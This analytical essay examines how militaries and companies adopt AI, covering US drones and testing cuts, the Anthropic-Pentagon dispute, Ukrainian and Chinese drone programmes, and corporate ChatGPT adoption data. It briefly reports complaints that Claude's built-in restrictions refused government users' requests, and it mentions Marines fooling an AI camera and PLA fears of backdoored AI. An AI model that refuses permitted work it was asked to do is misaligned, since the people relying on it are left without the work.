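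The LUCAS drone entered service much faster. SpektreWorks, a company with perhaps as few as fifteen employees, won a $30 million contract in the summer of 2025, and the drone was flying in combat against Iran less than a year later. Steckler credits small, specialized firms for this speed. Copying the design from Iran's Shahed probably helped too, because much of the experimentation was already done. It probably also helped that a drone that flies to a target and explodes does much the same job as a missile, which the military already knows how to use. LUCAS is cheap and demands little organizational change, so its quick adoption fits adoption capacity theory. It is less clear how many drones such a small company can build.

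### What a major war would change

Steckler argues that a total war against an equal, such as China, would remove or reduce most of these obstacles. Political resistance would disappear first, and bureaucracy would speed up soon afterward. After Pearl Harbor, the government set up a War Production Board with sweeping powers over industry within weeks. Commanders would keep favoring familiar weapons at first, but would give them up once they suffered real losses. Testing would also get shorter.

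Money and urgency would help less with the other obstacles. American labor would still be expensive, and a factory that hadn't been built before a war couldn't supply batteries in its first month. Some technical problems might also remain unsolved, and thousands of units would still have to learn how to use what they received. Steckler therefore thinks that what a military has built and practiced with before a war matters far more than what it can improvise.

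Historical examples give some support to both halves of the claim. America mobilized quickly in the Second World War, but it had two years to prepare before entering. The United States agreed in May 2023 to send F-16 fighters to Ukraine, which was fighting for survival, but the first jets arrived only in August 2024. In Iraq and Afghanistan, where the United States faced no threat to its existence, troops waited years for mine-resistant vehicles. These are selected examples, though, and nobody can test the prediction about China without the war.

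The claim also complicates adoption capacity theory. Horowitz allows that a lost war can make a military more flexible, but he measures capacity before an innovation appears. If fear can make an organization more flexible within months, peacetime measurements will underestimate what it can do in a crisis. Motive would then affect both a military's budget and its ability to change.

A military in a hurry also accepts more accidents. The Army Air Forces rushed the B-29 bomber into production before they had finished testing it, and engine problems destroyed more of the planes than the enemy did.

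### Testing and the rules for autonomous weapons

*Test and evaluation* means the trials that a military system must pass to show that it works and is safe enough to field. American law requires weapons to undergo field tests "under realistic combat conditions", with the kind of people who will use them. A realistic test of AI includes an enemy who is trying to fool the system. US Marines got past an AI surveillance camera by hiding in cardboard boxes and pretending to be trees, a weakness that a test in which everyone walked normally would have missed.

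The main rule on autonomous weapons, the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Steckler calls the wording deliberately loose. The directive does not say which levels are appropriate or require a person to approve every shot. The Trump administration has kept the directive, one of the few Biden-era AI policies to survive, but ordered an update by September 2026. Commanders must also follow the law of armed conflict, whatever software they use.

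In May 2025 the Pentagon cut the staff of its testing office by nearly 74 percent and its budget by 80 percent, so the budget per remaining employee fell by almost a quarter. Two former heads of the office warned that troops could end up with "shiny new tools that fail when it matters most." Steckler accepts that soldiers can try out cheap, simple drones themselves, but thinks complex autonomous systems need more testers, including people who attack the systems as an enemy would.

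According to Sullivan, Hegseth's January 2026 strategy treats AI as a race and holds that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". It orders officials to review the funding of exercises and experiments that do not make meaningful use of AI. A commander who doubted a new system could previously wait with little consequence, but waiting may now put funding at risk. The office that could have settled the doubt has also lost most of its staff.

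The US military leads in fielding much of this technology, so its dates are the benchmark for others. The Pentagon began using Claude in 2024, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. Steckler still lists realistic testing of such models for war as an unsolved problem, so the military has used them for at least two years without a solution. By contrast, the directive on fully autonomous weapons already exists while the weapons are still rare. That is unusually early for a safety rule, but this one is so vague that it may not prevent much until someone defines it more precisely.

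### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In July 2025 the Pentagon gave contracts to Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic, as Albon reported in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (2025). Each contract was worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms prohibited the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Hegseth told the department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On February 24 he gave Anthropic three days to agree, and on February 26 the company refused, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

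The next day Hegseth labeled Anthropic a risk to the military's supply chain and banned defense contractors from doing any business with it, even work unrelated to the military. The same day, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products. Hegseth made the label formal on March 3. Sullivan notes that the military reportedly used Claude in the opening operations against Iran less than 24 hours after the first announcement.

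According to NTD, the Pentagon has said it does not intend to use Claude for either purpose. The argument is therefore mainly about who gets to decide. The government's supporters object to giving a supplier what AFPI, a think tank allied with Trump, calls a "private veto over lawful operations". The military also had practical complaints. Officers who depend on a tool have good reason to want to know beforehand whether it will refuse, and according to Stanciuc's *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026), restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The two sides had also disagreed over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation already under way.

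Anthropic's case is largely about the punishment. A customer who dislikes a supplier's terms can go elsewhere, but the government went much further. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic argues in its latest petition that the Secretary would have "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without needing any evidence of hostility.

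Anthropic sued in two courts under different laws and got opposite results. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on August 27. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls the government's evidence "slim", and she found that the supply chain risk designation was "unlawful retaliation", according to Kelley's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (2026). She permanently blocked the wider measures but left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude, as Popular AI explains in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (2026). On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude under a 2018 law on supply chain security. The majority found that the Pentagon had acted over a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not over the company's political views.

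On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings that favored the government in three major cases since 2018.

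The Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools, including Claude, by early October, according to *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026), a BBC story carried by Prensa Libre. In March it had ordered Claude's removal within 180 days, a deadline that fell in early September. On September 10 its technology chief, Emil Michael, told reporters that the work was about 90 percent done and that Maven had switched away from Claude months earlier. Michael says that Maven's users prefer the newer versions of ChatGPT and find xAI's Grok faster, though he has an interest in defending the change. He also admits that relying on a single model was a mistake, regardless of which company made it.

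The removal is good evidence that money makes it easier for a military to switch AI suppliers. The US military could afford four suppliers at once, and it replaced a leading model throughout its classified systems in about seven months, during a war. A poorer military might have had to accept Anthropic's terms or do without.

The dispute also shows how easily a buyer can get rid of a safeguard that a supplier imposes. The ban on lethal autonomous use counts as a safety practice, since it keeps a model that makes mistakes from killing people without a human decision. The surveillance ban has more to do with civil liberties. Both bans were in force while the military was using Claude and ended when it stopped. Steckler reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed contracts without the safeguards Anthropic had demanded, and that each lost employees over it. Commanders also resented the locks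 on nuclear weapons, but an elected government had the right to overrule the commanders. A company has only its contract, which gives it little power to keep a safeguard in place when three competitors are ready to replace it.

### Whether caution slows adoption

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI is a "normal technology", like electricity or the internet, and will spread gradually because organizations change slowly, regulators slow adoption, and fitting a new system into existing work is expensive. These obstacles should matter most where mistakes can kill. Sullivan gives the example of health care, where AI tools are mature but doctors hesitate to use them, partly because they may be liable for harm if they rely on a tool that is not yet standard practice.

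Sullivan, a law professor at West Point, thinks militaries are different. A general who waits to adopt AI may lose to an enemy who already uses it. When a system fails, taxpayers and foreign civilians bear most of the harm, and secrecy makes the failure hard to see. He points to Israel, whose forces used AI to go from identifying 50 targets a year in Gaza to 100 a day. The legal limit on expected civilian harm applies to each strike separately, so a longer list of targets can lead to many more civilian deaths without any single strike breaking the rules. Narayanan and Kapoor treat military AI as an exception with "unique dynamics", so Sullivan is extending their argument more than refuting it.

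Sullivan describes rapid adoption of AI and Steckler describes slow adoption, but they mostly examine different technologies. Sullivan's evidence is about targeting software and chatbot purchases, while Steckler's is mainly about machines that have to work beside American troops. Software may be easier to field. Another possibility is that militaries move faster when mistakes will hurt other people than when mistakes will hurt their own soldiers.

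One of Steckler's interviews supports the second explanation. In 2024, while the US Navy was fighting the Houthis off Yemen, a warship captain delayed installing an AI software update because of uncertainty about using it in combat. Installing software is easy, but if this update had failed, the crew might have died. This is only one case, and the comparison would need many more.

Steckler instead takes the captain's decision as evidence that testing can speed up adoption. Troops avoid systems they do not trust, as they did with the Shadow, so a military that skips tests to save time may end up with equipment that nobody uses. The claim that troops avoid systems they distrust is well supported. It is less certain that testing would lead them to use the equipment, because tests build trust only if the system passes and the crews believe the results. The captain lacked training and doctrine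 as well as test results, and the Navy gave up on the Fire Scout after years of assessment.

Distrust can also lead people to use a system unsafely, which is worse than not using it, as when the captain of the *McCain* ran his ship's steering in backup mode. Similarly, a unit that must include AI in its exercises or risk its funding cannot easily avoid using the system, so it may use it in whatever way seems least troublesome, which the designers may never have tested.

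## Ukraine and China: two other militaries taking up AI

Unlike the United States, Ukraine is fighting for survival, and has far less money. China has money, and its leader has told the armed forces to adopt AI, but the country last fought a major war in 1979. Comparing the two helps test the objection that states adopt the weapons they badly want, whatever their organizations are like.

### Ukraine's drones

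Ukraine made 800,000 drones in 2023, 2.2 million in 2024 and at least 4 million in 2025, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine will build 7 million drones in 2026*. Many are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers by watching video from the drone's camera.

The usual figure for daily use, about 9,000, is a rough guess. DroneXL (2025) reports that a Ukrainian officer, asked at a conference, answered "about seven, eight, maybe nine thousand." Other evidence makes the guess plausible. In Ukrainska Pravda's *Around 60% of frontline strikes carried out by drones* (2025), Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, counts more than 304,000 drone missions in November 2025:

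304,000 missions ÷ 30 days ≈ 10,100 missions a day

Some drones fly many missions, so the number of drones in use each day is lower than that.

FPV drones are cheap to make in Ukraine because labor is cheap and the parts are often Chinese. One electronics maker told Steckler that its average worker earns $500 a month, about a tenth of comparable American pay. The drones' financial intensity is therefore low by Horowitz's measure, but an army that uses up millions of them still needs a lot of money. OSW (2025), a Polish think tank, puts Ukraine's 2025 budget for domestically made drones at about $18.5 billion, with another $5 billion added in July, together enough to buy at least eleven B-2 bombers. Even with that budget, OSW estimates that a brigade uses several hundred FPV drones a month but needs about 2,500.

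Lessons from the front reach manufacturers quickly. Brave1, a government-backed technology accelerator, runs a program, Test in Ukraine, that lets foreign companies try their equipment in combat. Sullivan writes that the companies get performance data in real time and almost immediate comments from military experts. The government also approves new unmanned systems faster. Approval took one to two years before 2022 and now takes as little as two weeks. Supply is still fairly centralized. Euromaidan Press' *Battlefield math is changing in Ukraine* reports that a new online system delivered 200,000 drones to units in 2025, while the defense ministry's procurement agency supplied 2.4 million FPV drones directly.

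Using cheap drones well also takes a lot of people. Ukraine trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025, and soldiers told a reporter that an FPV pilot needs about three months to become minimally effective. The drones therefore fall near the corner of Horowitz's grid for technologies that are cheap but organizationally demanding.

### How much the drones do by themselves

Every Ukrainian drone still needs at least one pilot. The AI on board mainly helps at the end of a flight. If jamming cuts the radio link, *terminal guidance* software keeps the drone heading for a target the pilot has already chosen. Other software recognizes targets or finds the way without satellite navigation.

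This limited help can be worth a lot. Steckler cites a 2025 estimate that AI-assisted navigation raises the share of drones reaching their targets from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. One Ukrainian company, The Fourth Law, sells guidance modules for $300. If such a module achieves that improvement on a $1,000 drone, the cost of each drone that arrives falls by about three quarters:

Without the module: $1,000 ÷ 0.15 ≈ $6,700

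With the module: $1,300 ÷ 0.75 ≈ $1,700

Steckler notes that precision remains low, so a drone that reaches the target area may still miss. But the module is cheap enough that an army would want it even in a less desperate war.

More ambitious autonomy has spread much less. The Fourth Law's chief executive said in January 2026 that reports of drone swarms were "overstated". Many units have dealt with jamming more simply, by running a fiber-optic cable from the pilot to the drone. Ukraine is therefore strong evidence that a military can quickly adopt cheap, piloted weapons with some AI in them, but much weaker evidence that it can do the same with weapons that choose their own targets.

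### What China buys and rehearses

China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), call their AI program "intelligentization". In Xi Jinping's scheme, it follows two earlier stages, in which the PLA acquired modern weapons and then connected them through digital networks. AI is supposed to manage the resulting data and speed up decisions. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 100 articles from journals and newspapers linked to the PLA, published between January 2024 and July 2025. Many are about speeding up the *kill chain*, the steps from finding a target to striking it.

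*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) analyzes more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. The PLA wanted software to help commanders choose targets, find ships and submarines, and predict social unrest. One request was for a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once. Most budgets were small, and the deadlines were often only three to six months away, which suggests that the PLA was experimenting widely.

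The PLA is less open to new companies than Ukraine is, since many of the requests require bidders to have operated for at least three years. But it makes exceptions and has asked for models from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company founded in 2023. It also wants American chips. A follow-up article, Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, concludes that access to such chips would help the PLA develop and deploy military AI. China gets less for its money when it buys advanced chips, much as the Pentagon does when it has to avoid Chinese drone parts.

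A request for proposals shows only what the PLA wants. Wang and colleagues found reports from several regions that units were using AI to manage supplies, but only conceptual discussion of using it to speed up combat decisions or coordinate groups of machines.

In March 2026 Chinese state television showed a full demonstration of Atlas, which launches a swarm of drones from a ground vehicle. In August China Military Online's *Unmanned Equipment Deployed in Combat Training* (2026) showed soldiers training alongside robot dogs and drones. When Chinese troops took part in Russia's Center-2026 exercise that autumn, drone "swarms" gave ground units information about targets, according to *Chinese PLA completes Russia’s Center-2026 exercise with 99A tanks, unmanned systems* (Li, 2026). All of this comes from official or state media, which have a strong incentive to show successes. Even CETC, a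 state-owned electronics company that promotes swarms, warns against judging them by the spectacle of hundreds of drones flying together, according to *Drone swarm tech valued by both defense and civilian sectors* (Liang, 2026).

Chinese brigades are also working out how to defend themselves against drones. Analysts in The Star's *How are Chinese infantry units training to survive drone-filled battlefields?* (2026) warn that duplicated effort could slow them down. Experimenting in many units at once helps only if the units share what they learn.

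### What Chinese officers say is in the way

PLA authors are fairly frank about their difficulties. They say they lack realistic data, especially for underwater operations and complex air combat. They propose to collect more in exercises, generate artificial data, and design algorithms that can learn from small samples. They also worry about hidden backdoors, AI systems that generate false information, and "information cocoons", in which an officer sees only the explanations the software provides.

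Many of their concerns are about people. The PLA has long complained of "five incapables" among its officers, who often struggle to assess a situation, understand their superiors' intent, make their own operational decisions, deploy forces and handle surprises. Probasco and colleagues think the PLA is especially interested in AI advice because it does not trust these officers' judgment. If the advice works, AI would partly replace the organizational capital the PLA lacks, and Horowitz's theory would underestimate how quickly a rigid military can improve.

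But Liu Kui, of the Nanjing Army Command College, argues that the success of such operations depends on whether the people using the AI ask it the right questions and understand its limits. An officer who cannot evaluate a situation alone will have trouble noticing when the software gets it wrong. Liu's view seems more likely to hold in rare and confusing situations, where checking the software matters most. For routine work such as tracking supplies, AI could probably help even a weak officer.

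### Scoring the two militaries

Outsiders cannot see most of the PLA's internal documents, so the scores below are judgments based on public evidence. Hindsight may also bias the scores, because Ukraine's success with drones is already known.

| | Ukraine | China |
|---|---|---|
| Financial intensity | Low for each drone, though the total bill is large | Low for trial software, high for linking sensors and weapons across a whole force |
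| Breadth of core task | Broad in wartime, since units drop whatever fails | Broad on paper, but leaders also demand political loyalty |
| Experimentation | High, much of it in combat | Apparently high, through many small and short projects |
| Organizational age | 31 years at the 2022 invasion, counting from independence | 77 years, counting from 1949 |
| Threat | Invasion | Rivalry with the United States, but no war |

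These scores fit the theory. Ukraine's young military, which experiments a lot, adopted a cheap weapon very quickly. China's older military, which has weak officers, has moved more slowly on a harder project. This is despite an announced defense budget that has nearly doubled since 2013, according to the Pentagon report that Small Wars Journal quotes.

Ukraine's score for experimentation depends on the date, however. In 2021, a year before the invasion, its military took between one and two years to approve a new unmanned system. Senior leaders also resisted FPV drones at first because the drones seemed low-tech, and Russia gained an early advantage. Demand from the front then overrode their doubts. The military had aged only a year between 2021 and the invasion, so its age cannot explain such a quick change, but the invasion can. In Ukraine, then, threat produced much of the experimentation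 that Horowitz counts as capacity.

Nobody was trying to conquer Russia, but Syrskyi has said that it and Ukraine each use 4,000 to 5,000 FPV drones a day. Heavy losses at the front may therefore push a military to adopt a weapon even when the state's survival is not at stake. The lack of an enemy inflicting such losses would also help explain why the US Army could keep the failing Shadow drone for so long.

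But Ukraine has not been able to get or use everything it badly wants. After its first F-16 fighters arrived, it needed several more months before it could fly them consistently, and it suffered crashes linked to pilot error in that time. It does not have fully autonomous drones, although jamming gives it an excellent reason to want them. The threat it faces made the most difference where the weapon was cheap, simple and already on sale.

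Xi's ambitions have had less visible effect. By 2020 he was calling for intelligentization, but in December 2025 the Pentagon judged that China was still developing the concepts and capabilities for it, according to California Insider's *5 Key Findings From the Pentagon Report on China’s Military*. A leader's strong desire for military AI does not seem to be enough to get it adopted. This is weaker evidence than the Ukrainian case, because the PLA may hide its best systems and Xi's deadline for a world-class military is mid-century.

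The PLA can reorganize when Xi orders it to. In April 2024 it dissolved one of its main branches and set up an Information Support Force to run its networks. But the leadership is still purging commanders it considers insufficiently loyal, according to *U.S. China Security and Foreign Affairs Year in Review* (2025) from the USCC, a commission that advises Congress. Purges could make an organization more flexible by removing some officers with old positions to defend, but they may also make the remaining officers afraid to report that a favored project has failed.

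Ukraine and China also differ in their access to combat data, a factor that neither Horowitz nor his critics emphasize. Ukraine collects this data every day, while PLA researchers have to simulate it. The PLA can pay for more exercises, but they can't fully reproduce an enemy who is trying to win.

The objection holds for Ukraine's cheap drones but not as a general rule. Ukraine and China differ in money, threat, organization and choice of technology, so comparing them cannot show how much each factor matters. The change within Ukraine after 2022 is better evidence, because its military was the same organization before and after.

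### Testing at the front

One Ukrainian soldier, asked about the risk that new equipment will fail in combat, told Steckler, "If something goes bad, we simply stop using it." This approach is sensible for a cheap drone whose faults are obvious to its pilot, but it works badly for rare faults. If a guidance program picked the wrong target once in 10,000 flights, the army, at 9,000 flights a day, would make about one such mistake a day. A brigade flying 300 drones a month would see one roughly every 33 months and might never suspect the software. Someone has to collect reports from many brigades to find the fault.

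Sullivan's concern about who bears the harm also applies here, because companies that test in Ukraine get the data while Ukrainian soldiers and civilians bear the risk. This criticism is strong when Ukraine could easily do without the equipment, but weaker when soldiers urgently need it, because delaying it for a year of careful trials would also lead to deaths. Testing before fielding can also miss problems. The American Switchblade drone, for example, performed poorly in Ukraine because its early tests had not prepared it for such heavy jamming.

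Ukraine's best-documented failures are friendly fire and radio interference between friendly drones. Steckler describes both as widespread but gives no rates, and both can occur without AI. Ukraine made 800,000 drones in 2023 and still had these problems when he wrote in August 2026, so its exposed period is already about three years. Ukraine and Russia are the leaders in mass drone warfare, and the United States will be a follower. Its exposed period could be much shorter if it learns from them how to share the airwaves before it buys drones in such numbers.

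The PLA is not fighting a war in which it could test its systems, so it depends on trials and exercises. *Enhance use of AI to develop intelligent military* (Varma, 2026) reports that Xi called for "rigorous combat-oriented test and evaluation" in July 2026. Researchers at a PLA institute have published a method for rating how vulnerable its AI systems are. Neither fact shows how thoroughly the PLA tests a system before a brigade receives it. The PLA publishes little about its accidents, so the lack of known failures doesn't show that its systems are safe.

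### How far the international rules have spread

In February 2023 the United States launched a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. The declaration is not legally binding, but states that endorse it promise, among other things, to test military AI throughout its life and to be able to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. Dozens of states have endorsed it, but China and Russia have not.

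The declaration came out at the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), a series started by the Netherlands and South Korea. Each summit has produced a nonbinding document. The table follows *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (RSIS, 2026), except for the last count of states, which comes from the list in *A Coruña Declaration* (Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026).

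| Summit | Document | States endorsing it | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, 2023 | Call to Action | More than 50 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, 2024 | Blueprint for Action | More than 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | Pathways to Action | 45 by July 2026 | No | No |

Ukraine was one of only 35 states, out of 85 at the 2026 summit, that signed the declaration on the spot, according to RBC-Ukraine's *US and China refuse to sign declaration on military use of AI*. *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (Waldersee, 2026) reports that, according to delegates, tension between the United States and its European allies had made some countries hesitate. If so, the falling number of signatories partly reflects politics that have little to do with AI.

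The 2026 document supports international law, structured testing and informed human decisions. It leaves out a proposal for a binding agreement to keep humans in control of nuclear launches. Biden and Xi had accepted the basic principle in 2024, but a binding commitment is harder to accept. RSIS finds the omission unsurprising because no nuclear-armed state voted for a 2025 United Nations resolution on AI and nuclear weapons.

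Whether a country signed is a poor guide to how it tests weapons. Ukraine endorsed structured testing but approved some weapons within two weeks, though it could argue that constant feedback from the front is a kind of testing. The United States declined to sign, but its law still requires realistic trials.

China signed in 2023, and Wang and colleagues found little discussion of uncontrolled AI or escalation in the PLA articles from the following two years. The PLA is more willing to discuss other countries' risks. When Google loosened its limits on military AI in 2025, the PLA used one of its official social media accounts to warn the United States against "opening Pandora's box".

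The date a state signs therefore cannot serve as the start date for its safety practice. Dating that start would require knowing when its units began to test and use AI differently, which none of the summit documents records. UNIDIR (2026), the United Nations' disarmament research institute, notes that the 2026 document itself prioritizes putting the principles into practice.

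## Companies that buy AI

Companies, like terrorist groups, are numerous enough to study statistically, and thousands of them could buy the same AI product at about the same time. The most detailed comparison is of companies' adoption of ChatGPT Enterprise, the version of OpenAI's chatbot that a company buys for its staff and manages centrally. This comparison can be used to test, in rough numerical terms, whether money or organizational capital predicts adoption.

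### Who bought ChatGPT Enterprise

*How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) matched OpenAI's customer records to the published accounts of American public companies. It compares 417 adopters with 11,784 public companies that had no ChatGPT Enterprise account. The 417 are a random sample, used to avoid revealing commercially sensitive information. Companies that had bought some other OpenAI product are in neither group.

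| Median in 2024 | Adopters | Non-adopters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $2,275 million | $210 million | 10.9 |
| Employees | 2,934 | 424 | 6.9 |
| Market value | $4,997 million | $316 million | 15.8 |
| Research and development spending | $113 million | $9.9 million | 11.4 |
| Property, plant and equipment | $271 million | $44 million | 6.2 |

The adopters are much larger on every measure. This is also true within industries, where companies in the top quarter by revenue were 7.2 percentage points more likely than the rest to adopt in a given year. But the size difference fits both explanations, because a big company usually has more money and also more managers, trainers and technical staff.

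### Organizational capital in dollars

To separate them, Chatterji and colleagues needed a measure of organizational capital that they could calculate for thousands of companies. They used selling, general and administrative spending, the accounting category for costs such as managers' salaries, advertising and office staff. Some of this money pays for things that last, such as working routines and trained people. The researchers therefore treat it like an investment, adding up the spending of past years and writing off 20 percent of the total each year:

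stock this year = 0.8 × stock last year + spending this year

A company that spends a steady $100 million a year ends up with a stock of $500 million, because at that level it writes off as much as it adds each year. The researchers divided each company's 2021 stock by its number of employees. ChatGPT came out the following year, so the measure meets Horowitz's requirement that it predate the outcome.

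They then estimated how the probability of adopting in a given year changes with the logarithm of this stock, among companies with similar workforces, revenue, assets and industries. The coefficient is 0.020. For a company with twice the stock per employee, this means:

0.020 × ln 2 ≈ 0.014

The probability of adoption is about 1.4 percentage points higher, which is sizable because only 3.4 percent of the companies in the sample are adopters.

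Without technology companies and sectors that do a lot of research, the coefficient on organizational capital falls to 0.010 and is no longer statistically significant. This does not show that organizational capital stops mattering elsewhere, because the smaller sample's 95 percent confidence interval, roughly −0.004 to 0.024, includes both zero and the original estimate. Accumulated research spending has a smaller coefficient, 0.004 in the full sample and 0.003 in the restricted one, but it remains significant in both. That fits poorly with Horowitz's view that general research spending is a poor guide to whether an organization can change.

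Revenue per employee also predicts adoption, with a coefficient of 0.006 in the full sample of the same regression. The coefficient on organizational capital is three times as large, but the two coefficients show relative importance only if companies vary equally on both measures. Organizational capital is also measured in money, and a rich company can afford more administration.

Motive is a bigger problem, as it was for the data on suicide bombing. A company that spends heavily on sales and administration employs many people to write and summarize documents, which is what a chatbot does best. Such a company may buy ChatGPT because it has more use for it, whether or not the company is better at changing.

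The results for physical capital are ambiguous in the same way. Companies with more property, plant and equipment per employee are less likely to adopt AI, so owning expensive assets does not help a company take it up. But a steel mill may have less use for a chatbot than a law firm does. The relationship almost disappears within narrower industries, which suggests that the type of work explains most of it.

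The regressions also leave out company age. Adding founding dates would make them a closer test of Horowitz's claim that older organizations are more rigid.

Chatterji and colleagues make no causal claim. Their data cover only one supplier's product, so some of the non-adopters may be heavy users of a competitor's. Three of the five authors work for OpenAI, which paid the other two as contractors and benefits from a finding that successful firms are its customers. The evidence suggests that organizational capital predicts adoption, but it isn't strong enough to rule out money or need.

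### From buying to using

A company can pay for AI accounts that few of its employees use. Among companies that have adopted ChatGPT, one with twice as many employees as another gets about 37 percent less text from it per employee. The average active user sends about as many messages in a large company as in a small one, so the difference comes from the share of employees who use it at all. A trial in one department would produce this pattern, because one department is a smaller share of a larger company's workforce.

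Companies use the product more after they buy it. Total output for all customers rose sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026, and fourfold among companies that were already customers in June 2025. Staff mostly use the product for writing, technical computer work and drafting messages. Trainees and other early-career workers send eight or nine more messages a week than the average user in their company, while executives send fewer than average. Like the US military's chatbots, the product mainly speeds up work that people already did.

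*AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (Yu, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) examines how deeply companies have adopted AI. It draws on every paragraph that mentions AI in the annual reports that 510 large American companies filed with the securities regulator from 2016 to 2025. A language model used these paragraphs to score each company from 1 (no sign of current use) to 5 (AI is central to the company's strategy and built into its operations). Companies face legal penalties for misleading investors, so these reports should contain less hype than press releases.

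| Share of companies with a score of 5 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3.1% | 11.4% |
| Technology | 13.5% | 50.0% |
| Finance | 0% | 3.8% |
| Everything else | 1.0% | 5.7% |

Outside technology and finance, deep adoption grew almost sixfold in three years but still reached only about one company in eighteen. These companies are among the richest in the world and could all pay for AI, so the slow spread of deep adoption suggests that a lack of money isn't holding most of them back.

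The scores for individual companies are unreliable. Palantir, the maker of Maven, scores 5 in 2022, 3 in 2023 and 5 again in 2024. Netflix, well known for its automated recommendations, scores 1 in all ten years. A report shows what a company chose to tell investors, which can change while its operations stay the same. The averages are more trustworthy, since across industries they correlate at 0.76 with the US Census Bureau's survey of AI use.

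Yu and colleagues also found that profits follow a J-curve, falling early in adoption and rising later. Outside the technology sector, a company's profit margin was 2.7 percentage points lower while it was trying AI in particular products or processes than when it reported not using AI. The average margin in the data is about 12 percent, so this is a drop of more than a fifth. At the deepest level of adoption, the margin was 12.6 points higher than when the company reported not using AI.

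The high end of the curve is based on only 19 companies, which may have been able to afford AI because they were already successful, rather than becoming successful because of AI. The early dip is no longer statistically significant when the researchers compare companies in the same sector and year. If the dip is real, though, a company has to survive a period of lower profits while it reorganizes, even if the software is cheap. Horowitz's measure of financial intensity leaves out this cost.

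Deep adoption of AI is rarer than the usual figures on AI use suggest, and those figures vary widely. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that the share of American businesses using AI was between 17 and 20 percent from December 2025 to May 2026, and that 20 to 23 percent expected to be using it within the next six months. *How Much Are Firms Spending on AI* (Barrero, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) puts the share at 78 percent, based on responses from senior executives.

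Part of the gap comes from counting every business equally, regardless of size. Using the Census Bureau's survey, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) found in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* that 18 percent of firms used AI around the end of 2025, but these firms employed 32 percent of workers. Estimates also depend on who is surveyed. Allen (2026) compares the surveys in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* and reports that about 41 percent of individuals said they used generative AI for work in November 2025. In Australia, 44 percent of small and medium-sized firms used AI in February 2026, according to Saadeldin (2026) in *AI adoption insights*.

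Most American companies that use AI still use it narrowly. Bonney and colleagues found that 57 percent use it in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing.

### What AI costs the buyer

The research group Epoch AI estimates in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. In an extreme example, the cost of scoring 75 percent on a PhD-level science test fell 750-fold in less than 18 months, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents. The average rate would give about a 47-fold drop over 18 months.

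AI that a company rents has low financial intensity by Horowitz's measure, because each use is cheap and the market is civilian. The developer pays to train the model and spreads the cost over all its customers. Falling prices reduce financial intensity further, at least for companies that are satisfied with the performance of last year's models.

Companies are nevertheless spending more on AI. Barrero and colleagues report an average of $1,358 per employee in 2025 and an expected $2,068 in 2026. If prices fell 13-fold while budgets grew by half, the larger budget would buy about 20 times as much AI at last year's level of performance. In practice, buyers also use AI more and move to better models. The spending figures also include staff training and technical support, and there is no reason to expect those to get cheaper nearly as fast. As model prices fall, organizational change therefore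 makes up a larger share of the cost of adoption.

The average also hides how little most companies spend. More than half expect to spend no more than $200 per employee in 2026, while the top tenth expect to spend at least $2,800. Even the higher amount would be affordable for a typical company without ChatGPT Enterprise. With the median 424 employees and $210 million in revenue, it would pay:

424 × $2,800 ≈ $1.2 million, or about 0.6 percent of revenue

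Yu and colleagues found no clear link between AI adoption and capital spending, as one would expect if most companies rent AI instead of building their own data centers.

Light use of chatbots, which demands little organizational change, has spread faster than deep integration, as adoption capacity theory predicts. The theory's prediction about who gains fits the evidence less well. Horowitz expects cheap but organizationally demanding innovations to threaten the leading players, yet large companies have adopted AI first, and Chatterji and colleagues think it could widen their lead. The mismatch may arise because Chatterji and colleagues' financial comparison covers only public companies. It leaves out start-ups, which would probably be the challengers Horowitz has in mind.

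### Absorptive capacity

In 1990 Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal introduced the term *absorptive capacity* for an organization's ability to recognize, assimilate and apply new knowledge from outside. They argued that this ability depends largely on what the organization already knows, and that a firm's own research helps build it.

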